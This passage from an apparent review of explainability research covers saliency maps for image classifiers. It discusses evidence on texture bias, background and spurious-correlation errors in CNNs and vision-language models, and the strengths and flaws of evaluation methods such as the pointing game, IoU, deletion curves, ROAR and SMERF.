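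A classifier can be right and highly confident about an image that people find meaningless. Carter and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation of such a prediction would have to look like nonsense to people. They warn that explanation methods designed to match human expectations may lead users to think a model works as intended.

### Was texture bias overstated?

Even when a network uses the object in an image, it may not use the features people would. In an influential 2019 experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software to combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks, then the standard kind for images, are biased towards texture.

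Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify several problems with that experiment. The texture also carried colours and pieces of outline from its source, and it covered the whole picture while the shape filled only part of it. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

Their own experiment removed one kind of information at a time. A smoothing filter reduced texture, and converting the images to greyscale removed colour. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. CLIP is a network trained to match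 images with captions.

| | Texture reduced | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the pieces of the 6 × 6 grid were shuffled. A network that relied only on texture should lose little accuracy, because the pieces keep their surface patterns. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ResNet-50 relied mainly on local shape, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence.

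The method has its own weaknesses, which the researchers acknowledge. Their filter left about half the texture in place by their own measure, and shuffling creates artificial edges that may themselves lower a network's accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when they reduced texture, while people lost almost nothing, so it did use texture more than people did.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They objected that the original score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They replaced the mixed images with separate pictures of shapes and textures, chosen so that people could recognise both. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77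 on the old test and 0.49 on theirs. CLIP and DINOv2 models leaned towards shape.

Kim and colleagues validated their test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected, such as a higher shape score after training meant to encourage the use of shape. This is reasonable, but it makes surprising results look like faults in the test. Because each picture contains only one of the two cues, the test measures how well a network can use each cue, not which one influences it more when both are present.

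Together, the two papers make a good case that texture bias was overstated as a general property of convolutional networks, but they don't show that networks recognise objects as people do. The basic ResNet-50 failed on scrambled pictures that people could still name. The features that networks rely on also vary with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour.

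### Errors that have other causes

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) argues that a fall in accuracy on photographs with unusual backgrounds doesn't by itself show that the backgrounds caused it. The paper examines CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy. The hard set is meant to test unusual backgrounds, but the sets also differ in other ways, such as the animals' poses. CLIP can base its prediction on the jaguar in a photograph and still label it a cheetah, and it can label a water ouzel correctly because of the surrounding water.

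CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in the easy set and 46.6% of those in the hard set. Agarwal and colleagues attributed 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% of those on the hard set to the background, which is about 2.0% and 3.4% of all the photographs in each set. On their figures, background errors account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference between the sets, or roughly a tenth. Confusion between similar categories was far more common.

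Unlike the experiments above, this diagnosis depends on a saliency map. The researchers group similar patches of the image, hide each group from CLIP, and record how much the image's match with a label drops. If the resulting map mostly overlaps the background, they attribute the error to the background. The method did better than competing methods on standard faithfulness tests, but it can still be wrong about individual images.

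The method may also miss some background errors, because the map is computed for the label CLIP chose. Suppose CLIP labels a white bear on ice a polar bear, but labels the same bear on grass a brown bear. The map for "brown bear" could highlight the animal, and the method would count the error as object-driven even though changing the background caused it. The true share of background errors could therefore be higher than Agarwal and colleagues estimate.

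The COVAR dataset was built for a more controlled test. It starts with 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories. An image-editing model placed each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. Varying the object's size, viewpoint, orientation and other properties brought the total to 396,000 images. When only the background changed, one version of CLIP lost an average of 23.8 points of accuracy. The loss ranged from almost nothing for some categories to more than 50 points for others.

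Across 18 CLIP-type models, between 14% and 36% of errors were attributed to the background when only the background varied. When the object's size also varied, the range rose to 28–51%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much without a similar rise in background errors, so a drop in accuracy does not reliably indicate its cause. Larger models were generally more accurate, but the share of their errors attributed to the background was not consistently smaller.

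### Removing patches from vision transformers

A masked picture may look unlike anything in the training data. Vision transformers offer a way around this problem. They split an image into patches and process them as a sequence, so an experimenter can leave out a patch without replacing it.

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) split each ImageNet photograph into 196 patches, removed them one at a time, and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct label fell. They divided the average effect of the patches outside the object's bounding box by the average effect of those inside it. A ratio below 1 means patches inside the box matter more, on average, than patches outside it.

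The researchers compared three networks with the same architecture but different training. On photographs that all three classified correctly, the average ratios were 0.54 for ordinary training with labels, 0.61 for a method that reconstructs missing parts of images, and 0.33 for DINO, which learns without labels by matching its outputs for different views of an image. All three relied more on object patches than on other patches, but how much more depended heavily on the training method.

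Averages per patch can be misleading when the object is small. For objects covering at most 40 patches, the ordinarily trained network had an average ratio of 0.37. At that ratio, if an object covers exactly 40 patches and each has an effect of 1, the 156 patches outside have a combined effect of 156 × 0.37, or about 58, against 40 for the object. This comparison is rough because the effects of single patches don't simply add up, but it means a network could depend mostly on the surroundings even with a ratio well below 1.

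Kang and colleagues also compared the most influential patch outside the box with the most influential one inside it. For small objects in photographs that at least one network had misclassified, the outside patch had the larger effect on average in all three networks. In some photographs, the most important patches lay on a watermark. In sports photographs, the networks often relied more on the player than on a tiny ball.

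However, the area outside the box can include more than background. In ImageNet's space bar category, for example, the box leaves out the rest of the keyboard, which a person would also use to identify the space bar. Kang and colleagues therefore treat their ratio as a proxy for spurious correlation.

### Large vision-language models

Since 2020, much of this research has moved to models that combine images with language. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) studied how two such models, CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2, represent a scene. Both turn an image into a long list of numbers. The researchers made 300,000 pictures by pasting objects onto backgrounds, then compared the numbers for each picture with the sum of the numbers for the object alone and the background alone. The cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72–0.75 for similar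 networks trained on ImageNet labels.

If this holds for the boat photograph, CLIP represents it roughly as a boat plus a lake, and a classifier built on that representation can use either. Zaazou and Thomas tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. In one version, every waterbird in the training pictures is on water and every landbird on land. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's representations of these pictures got only 24.5% right on its worst combination of bird and background. Random guessing between the two answers would get about 50%, so for that combination the classifier mostly classified the birds by their background.

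Nothing in the training pictures showed whether the label "waterbird" referred to the bird or to the water. A person who knew the category names would assume they referred to the birds, but the classifier had only the pictures and labels to learn from.

Zaazou and Thomas then trained CLIP further. They averaged its representations of each object over many random backgrounds, and trained it to produce that average whatever the background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 91.8%. Ordinary training on the same pictures reached 71.4%, so seeing varied backgrounds explains only part of the gain. The new training also made the model worse at recognising backgrounds, which matters if someone wants to use it to identify places.

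Models that answer questions about images can also rely on misleading cues. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to come from a spurious correlation, such as inferring rain from an umbrella on a sunny day. The researchers generated pictures with and without the suspected cue, and kept a question only if removing the cue raised the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 questions, each with a different spurious correlation.

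All 15 models in the study scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the original images for these questions. The best scored 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

GPT-4o's low score follows from how the researchers chose the questions, so the other scores are more informative. Twelve models that played no part in the selection still scored below chance, which suggests that the same cues lead many models to the same wrong answers. But the benchmark can't show how common such errors are, because the researchers deliberately looked for them. Background context is only one of its six categories, and most of the questions involve objects that usually appear together or something prominent that draws attention from the relevant detail. The newest models tested were o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from the first half of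 2025, so the scores may not apply to the models of late 2026.

Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its score from 16% to 42%. Further training on generated examples had a larger effect, raising the score of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 35.2% to 78.4% on types of spurious correlation that weren't in its training examples. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that models depend on such shortcuts for part of their normal performance, which fits the earlier finding that backgrounds are useful evidence within a dataset.

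Any loss of performance may depend on the method. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes an object from a picture, much as in the boat example, and then asks the model whether the object is there. A model that answers "yes" must be relying on something other than the object. The paper then trains models to stop giving such answers while preserving their correct answers about objects that are present. After this training, models including Qwen3.5-9B named absent objects less often, and their overall performance stayed the same or improved in most of the settings tested.

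## Comparing explanations with human annotations and with pixel removal

When researchers don't know what evidence a network uses, they usually evaluate a saliency map by comparing it with the parts of the image that people mark or look at, or by removing the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how far the network's score falls.

### The pointing game and intersection-over-union

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game. The brightest point of the saliency map for a category, such as "sink", counts as a hit if it is on an object of that category that people had marked, or within 15 pixels of one, and as a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the share of points that are hits, calculated for each category and then averaged over the categories.

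The pointing game is easy when the object is large and central. On a standard set of 4,952 test photographs, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%. For one network, the simple gradient method scored 78.6% and layer-wise relevance propagation only 68.1%. Some researchers also thought that checking a single point made the test too easy. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) used an extended version that checks all of a map's bright points down to a chosen threshold.

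Intersection-over-union (IoU) compares whole regions. If M is the region that the map marks and B is the box that people drew around the object, then

IoU = area of (M ∩ B) / area of (M ∪ B)

The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap, and researchers often count 0.5 or more as a success.

In the invented boat example, suppose we divide the photograph into 100 equal squares and the box around the boat covers 24 of them.

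| | Squares marked | Shared with the box | Covered by either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (hull and sail) | 20 | 16 | 28 | 0.57 |
| Map B (water) | 40 | 4 | 60 | 0.07 |

Map A passes and map B fails, although map B is the faithful one.

The two scores can also rank methods differently. In the 2016 paper, one variant of the new method had the best pointing-game accuracy for every network tested. But when the researchers drew boxes around its bright regions, 57.0% of the boxes failed the 0.5 threshold, compared with 38.7% for a plainer variant. The first variant usually marked only the most distinctive part of an object, so its point landed on the object but its box was too small.

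### Why these scores are circular

High overlap with the object is a sign of faithfulness only if the network relied on the object, and the map was supposed to show whether it did. If the network relied on the background, a faithful map scores lower than an unfaithful one centred on the object. Even always pointing at the centre of the image, which uses no information about the network, scored higher than one of the attribution methods.

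The 2016 paper contains a likely example, a map for "sink" that was brightest on the faucet. The paper presents it as a typical failure and explains that the two objects often appear together, so the network's attention "falsely focuses on the faucet". If that explanation is right, the map correctly showed what the network relied on, but the pointing game counted it as a miss. The game was designed to test how well maps locate objects in crowded scenes, and the circularity arises when researchers use it to test faithfulness.

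Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected early to scoring explanations against human annotations. They argued that a network may recognise cows by the grass or cars by the road, so a score based on a box around the car would penalise a map for correctly marking the road. They still reported pointing-game results, with the caveat that a good map should score highly if the network has learned to rely on objects.

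In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical network that learns to look for a small cross at the bottom of x-rays, because every training x-ray that shows a tumour also has the cross. A user who sees a map focused on the cross will probably call the map bad. The same paper explains why object outlines can't serve as ground truth on ImageNet, where some birds appear only against certain backgrounds, such as trees. Benchmarks such as SMERF avoid the problem by testing maps on networks when the researchers already know what evidence those networks use.

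### Comparisons with human attention

Some researchers compare saliency maps with human attention maps, which record where people look or which parts of an image they find informative. With human attention maps, researchers don't have to assume that people use only the named object.

*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest comparison, with 79 experiments and 7,810 participants. It covered only 25 images, but needed so many people partly because the researchers made several detailed maps for each image. Some participants rated how recognisable small patches were. Others judged whether a dot on the image had moved, or reproduced its position from memory. The researchers added three eye-tracking maps from earlier work and combined all six into one map of what the tasks had in common.

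The map that best matched the combined human map, with a correlation of 0.71, was for AlexNet, an early and fairly simple network. It was produced by a smoothed form of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network. Methods based on guided backpropagation had an average correlation of 0.51, while Grad-CAM and similar methods averaged 0.27.

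The type of attribution method used to draw the map therefore heavily influenced how human a network looked, explaining 35.9% of the variance in similarity. The network's architecture explained 25.3%, and its training images only 1.5%. AlexNet itself had a low correlation when the researchers used Grad-CAM.

Langlois and colleagues then tested whether the marked regions mattered by masking images with saliency maps and showing people the results for a fifth of a second. People recognised an image better through its own map than through another image's map, and the advantage was larger for the AlexNet maps that resembled human ones. Masking an image with its own human map also changed networks' answers less than masking it with another image's human map.

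This is good evidence that the regions contain information useful to both people and networks. But a map from another image is a weak baseline, because it will often hide the object. The maps also show only locations, so the experiments can't establish that people and networks use the same features there. And a map that mostly traced edges could match human attention regardless of what the network had learned, since people also look at detailed areas.

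"Human attention" also varies with the task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystify Deep-learning AI for Object Detection using Human Attention Data*, compared people's eye movements with maps from different layers of an object-detection network. For the later layers, the average correlation was 0.36 when people were searching for objects and 0.19 when they were just looking at the pictures. For the earlier layers, it was 0.30 and 0.21. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layer and which human task it comes from.

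Human and saliency maps may differ for at least three reasons, according to *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024): the network may use unsuitable regions, the attribution method may misidentify the regions the network used, or people may be wrong about which regions matter. To investigate further, the researchers had people and a network classify the same image fragments.

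They took 60 photographs of objects, rooms and landscapes and hid all but the 5% of each that a map ranked highest. Two of the maps came from people, who had either looked at the picture while classifying it or outlined the most relevant area. The other two came from Grad-CAM and XRAI, a method that adds up Integrated Gradients scores over connected regions. New participants judged whether each fragment matched a label. The network classified the scene into one of 365 categories, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right category was among its top five. The table gives the results for lighthouses and windmills, with people's errors taken from the harder of two experiments.

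| Source of the visible 5% | People's error rate | Network's top-five accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 35% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% |

Both people and the network did worse with Grad-CAM than with XRAI, except on landscapes, where both did better with Grad-CAM, although the network was rarely right with either. With the human maps, people did equally well with drawn outlines and eye movements, but the network was right more than twice as often with the outlines. It also did better with the outlines than with the attribution maps, which were supposed to explain its own decisions.

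The disagreement may have little to do with evidence, since the two kinds of human map covered much the same areas. But the eye-movement maps were often scattered blobs with sharp edges, and Müller and colleagues suspect that this fragmentation confused the network, though they didn't test the idea. The agreement is limited too. At 5%, the network couldn't classify any of the rooms, and with larger fragments it classified rooms best with XRAI, the method people had found hardest for rooms. The researchers also caution that they used the same network to produce the saliency maps and classify the fragments, so the results can't show whether people and networks generally benefit from the same parts of an image.

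The parts of an image that people mark as relevant may not be the parts that help people most. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Zhang and others in which participants ranked pieces of a scene by their relevance to its category, and put the pieces of the main object first. A second group saw the pieces one at a time. They needed fewer pieces to identify the scene when the order came from a network's saliency map, which gave more weight to the surroundings, than when it came from the first group's ranking. This fits Buckner's warning that people's justifications for a judgement may not be its causes.

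### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a score that didn't depend on human expectations. Their deletion test works as follows:

1. Record the network's probability for its answer on the full image.
2. Set the pixels that the map ranks highest to zero and run the network again.
3. Repeat with the next pixels until the image is blank.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

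A small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

Suppose the boat covers 20% of the boat photograph, the water 40% and the sky 40%. Map A ranks the boat first, then the water, then the sky. Map B ranks the water first, then the boat, then the sky. The scores below are invented, on the assumption that blacking out a region has the same effect as erasing it did before.

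| Share removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Map B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

With map A, the first step removes the whole boat and the score barely moves. With map B, it removes half of the water and the score drops to 0.50. Once 60% of the pixels are removed, the boat and the water are gone in both cases, so the curves are the same from there. To get the area under each curve, we average each pair of neighbouring scores, multiply by the step of 0.2 and add up the results. Map B does better on this test, which doesn't require a person to mark where the boat is.

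Petsiuk and colleagues used the test to compare attribution methods, including their own, also called RISE. This method builds maps from random masks like those in the belief projection study. On ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet-50, RISE's average deletion area was 0.108, compared with 0.123 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion area was 0.727, compared with 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The scores weren't meant to measure how useful a map is to people, and they have since proved poor predictors of it.

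### Unnatural images and replacement values

As with the edited boat photograph, the score may fall during deletion just because the picture is unlike the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed a related problem with insertion. If the first region restored to a plain canvas happens to be oval, the network may classify it as a balloon with high confidence. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, but didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

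Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious the problem is by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so most of the original drop must have occurred because the damaged pictures looked different from those the network was trained on.

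The choice of replacement value can also favour particular methods. RISE builds its maps by dimming pixels to zero, and the deletion test scores maps by setting pixels to zero, so RISE has an obvious advantage on that test. This can't explain all of RISE's lead, because RISE also did best on the insertion test, which uses blur.

The value that replaces the removed pixels also affects the result. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that most attribution methods depend on a baseline, such as the black image used with Integrated Gradients. A test that blurs pixels instead of blackening them measures a different change, so a method with a black baseline may do badly on it without being wrong.

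Rankings of methods can be very unstable as a result. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, and then by removing the least important first. A faithful method should do well on both, but with a fixed replacement value the two rankings had a correlation of about zero. The paper proposed ROAD, a procedure that blends removed pixels into their surroundings. Some researchers now repeat the test with different replacements. *MambaLIFT* (2026) reports results with the mean colour and with a blur, and its method beat Integrated Gradients in both tests.

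Some removal scores can fail in cruder ways. Average Drop, a widely used score, multiplies the image by the saliency map and records how much the network's confidence falls. A map that marks every pixel leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this map's Average Drop was comparable to that of real attribution methods, but it correctly scored low on ROAD.

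### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to deal with unfamiliar images. For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test photograph with the mean colour. They trained new networks on the altered photographs and measured their accuracy. If the method had found the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply even after retraining.

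Three popular methods, the gradient method, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, did worse than removing pixels at random, on three datasets and at every level of removal. Two methods did far better than random. Both add noise to the image many times and combine the resulting maps, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

But ROAR tests a new network rather than the one the map explains. If we remove the water from every boat photograph and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise hulls, and its accuracy may hardly fall. Map B would then get a poor score even though it was right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant cue has been removed. Cai and colleagues describe the problem more generally as a gap between what a model has learned and what information the data contain.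 In Chen and colleagues' terms, ROAR partly measures whether a map is true to the data.

Cai and colleagues also found a more technical reason for the poor results. Some methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the network's answer. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so these pixels stay in the picture, and they often lie on the object. In one photograph of a kite, the pixels left after 90% removal still revealed the kite. When the researchers ranked pixels by the size of their scores and ignored the sign, retrained accuracy for Integrated Gradients fell to 6% below that for random removal, which showed that the method had found important pixels.

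They recommend keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's final layer so that the test stays closer to the original model. This tests whether the map highlights evidence that the model can use, without requiring it to highlight all the evidence in the picture. However, Hooker and colleagues had tried a version of keeping pixels with full retraining and found that it barely separated good methods from bad ones.

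Pixel-removal tests are also biased by the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred saliency maps before scoring them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. They also randomly removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs. A retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle. A network can learn to fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but it can't recover a bird that has been removed entirely.

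Maps with large, solid patches therefore have an advantage under ROAR whether or not they are faithful. People also expect maps like these, so ROAR can favor what people expect even though it was designed to exclude human expectations. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects. The networks may have relied on whole objects, but the bias that Song and colleagues found would produce the same result.

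For maps made with RISE, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still recommends using both approaches, checking faithfulness with either insertion and deletion tests or ROAR, and verifying that the maps overlap with regions experts have marked. If a network relied on a pen mark beside the tissue, a faithful map could pass the deletion test and fail the overlap test. Anyone who required a map to pass both would then discard the map that showed the network was relying on the pen mark.

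## Tests in which the network's true evidence is known

To judge a map that highlights a pen mark, someone has to know whether the network used the pen mark. Researchers can make sure they know this by building the case themselves. They usually work in three steps:

1. Make a dataset in which only one feature predicts the label.
2. Train a network on it and measure its accuracy on new examples.
3. Change that feature and the others one at a time, and check that only that feature affects the network's answers.

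Domeniconi and colleagues took the first two steps with six kinds of geometric shape, such as filled circles and empty squares, which they pasted onto crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every kind of shape appeared on the same range of backgrounds, so the background did not indicate the class. The networks still reached about 99% accuracy, which was possible only by using the shapes, so a map that highlights the background is wrong.

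The third step guards against clues that the researchers didn't mean to include. In *xaitimesynth*, Baer (2026) describes a software package that makes artificial time series, each with a known feature, and warns that the classes may also differ in their overall statistics, so a network could be accurate without using the intended feature. The package follows the same principle as CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark that supplies the true locations of relevant features for testing explanations of images.

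### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, took all three steps with a dataset they named BAM. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of ten kinds of object appeared 1,000 times in each of ten kinds of scene, so neither could be predicted from the other. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed one part of the picture at a time.

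| | Full picture | Object on plain grey | Scene without object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object network's accuracy | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene network's accuracy | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Random guessing would get 10%. Each network did slightly better without the part that was irrelevant to its task and fell to chance without the other part.

Yang and Kim still didn't know exactly how important each pixel was, but they knew that a dog matters much more to the object network than to the scene network. Their model contrast score is the map's average brightness over the object for the object network, minus the same average for the scene network. A good method should produce a large difference. Comparing two networks also prevents a method from doing well by giving every pixel a score of zero.

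Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the saliency methods. TCAV, which gives a whole concept such as "dog" one score instead of drawing a map, did slightly better. Guided backpropagation drew the edges of the dog much the same way for both networks. A person would probably find such a map convincing, but the dog is irrelevant to the scene network.

Another test used only the scene network and compared each picture with a copy without the object. The map should give a dog a lower score than the patch of scene that replaces it in the copy. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient method met this expectation most often. In a third test, the researchers adjusted a dog-like patch until adding it to a picture left the network's output almost unchanged. In over 80% of pictures, most of the other methods still gave the patch a much higher score than the same area had before. Yang and Kim suspect that methods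 that multiply their scores by the image's brightness are especially prone to this error, because a clearly visible object can then get a high score without affecting the output.

The researchers also varied how useful the dog was. They trained ten scene networks, the first on pictures with dogs in only one kind of scene, the second on pictures with dogs in two kinds, and so on up to all ten. The network trained with dogs only in bamboo forests correctly classified 97% of bamboo forests with a dog but only 78% of those without one. For the network trained with dogs in all ten kinds of scene, the figures were 95% and 93%. The dog's Grad-CAM and TCAV scores fell as it became less useful, while its scores from the other methods changed much less.

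These comparisons can show that a method ignores the network, but a good contrast score doesn't show that the method is accurate. A method could assign far too much importance to the dog for the scene network and still score well by assigning even more for the object network.

### Random labels and planted evidence

Planting a feature that perfectly predicts the label doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a 2020 experiment in which Adebayo and others gave dogs one kind of background and birds another. Adebayo's group assumed that a correct saliency map would highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures was highly accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both, so nobody could tell from its accuracy which of them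 it used on the full picture.

Their solution was to make the original content useless. They collected photographs of birds and paired species that are easy to confuse, such as two kinds of tern. They then gave each photograph one of two labels at random. Finally, they altered every photograph with the positive label in a particular way and left the negative ones unchanged. The alteration was one of the following:

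- blurring around the edge
- dimming in the centre
- a colour shift in a vertical stripe
- random noise in a vertical stripe
- a small text watermark

Nothing about the birds now predicts the label, so a network that ignores the alteration should get about 50% right. With 200 test photographs, the chance of getting 95% right by luck is far below one in a trillion.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, the researchers measured how much of each map's total attribution fell in the region that the alteration could affect. If sᵢ is the score of pixel i and F is that region, then

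attribution share = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

This share should be close to 1 whatever the size of the region. For a map of random numbers, it would equal the fraction of the image that the region covers.

They tested the gradient method, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's answers on altered copies, and SHAP approximates Shapley values. No method consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution on the informative regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. The rest of its attribution, almost a third, fell on pixels that carried no information about the label.

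Maps were often better at showing a watermark than at showing its absence. If a watermark always appears in the same corner of positive pictures, a network can answer "negative" because that corner is empty, and a faithful map would then highlight the empty corner. Zhou and colleagues allowed for this by using the same region for both labels. Readers are unlikely to think of a blank area as evidence, so they may be especially likely to misread explanations of negative answers.

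SHAP gave more attribution to watermarks in larger type, and no method reliably revealed the less visible alterations. Users most need an attribution map for these alterations, because they can see a large watermark without help.

In a further experiment, the birds kept some of their predictive value. The researchers preserved each original label with probability r, between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise flipped it. A network that used only the bird could then be right at most a fraction r of the time. Shapley values set a lower limit on how much credit the alteration should get. For example, suppose r = 0.8 and the network is always right:

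- If the alteration becomes known first, accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5.
- If the bird becomes known first, accuracy rises to at most 0.8, so the alteration adds at least 0.2.

The average of the two gains is at least 0.35, out of a total improvement of 0.5. The alteration should therefore get at least 70% of the credit, and in general at least 1.5 − r. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as it should. Attributions to the other kinds of alteration showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values.

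Zhou and colleagues found similar problems with text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used these words. Some researchers treat attention weights, the numbers a network uses to combine information from different words, as an explanation of its answer. But these words received only 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the text.

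However, although high accuracy shows where the useful information came from, other parts of the image could still have affected the network's scores. A bird's plumage might slightly raise or lower the score for "positive" without changing many answers, and a map that gave the plumage a little attribution would then be correct. This could explain small amounts of attribution outside the region, but it is a less plausible explanation for maps that mostly missed the region.

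### A worked example with two boxes

The tests above mostly involve one important region, but a network may combine several. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that identifies a baseball bat by a hitter and a glove. A correct map would highlight the hitter and the glove, although a person would expect it to highlight the bat.

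Their benchmark, SMERF, reduces this to black pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. A picture can contain a white letter (A or B), a large white box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small white box of 4 × 4 pixels, all in random positions. The letter stands for the bat, and the boxes stand for the hitter and the glove. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups of pictures, or "buckets".

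Suppose the rule is that a picture is positive only if both boxes are present. Each row of the table has three buckets, one with no letter, one with an A and one with a B.

| Buckets | Boxes in the picture | Label | What a correct map marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Neither | Negative | No object |
| 4–6 | Small only | Negative | No object |
| 7–9 | Large only | Negative | No object |
| 10–12 | Both | Positive | Both boxes, but not the letter |

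We get the last column by removing objects one at a time. If both boxes are present, removing either changes the answer to negative, so both matter. If only the large box is present, removing it leaves the answer negative, so the box doesn't matter. Adding, removing or changing the letter never changes the answer.

The researchers trained a network on 18,000 positive and 18,000 negative pictures. On new pictures, it was 100% accurate in buckets 1 to 10, 96.8% in bucket 11 and 97.6% in bucket 12. Pictures from different buckets could differ by a single object, so they could also check which objects changed the network's answers.

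They did the same for six other rules. In two, the label depends on only one object, either the large box or the letter. The other four are conditional. Under one, for example, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it isn't.

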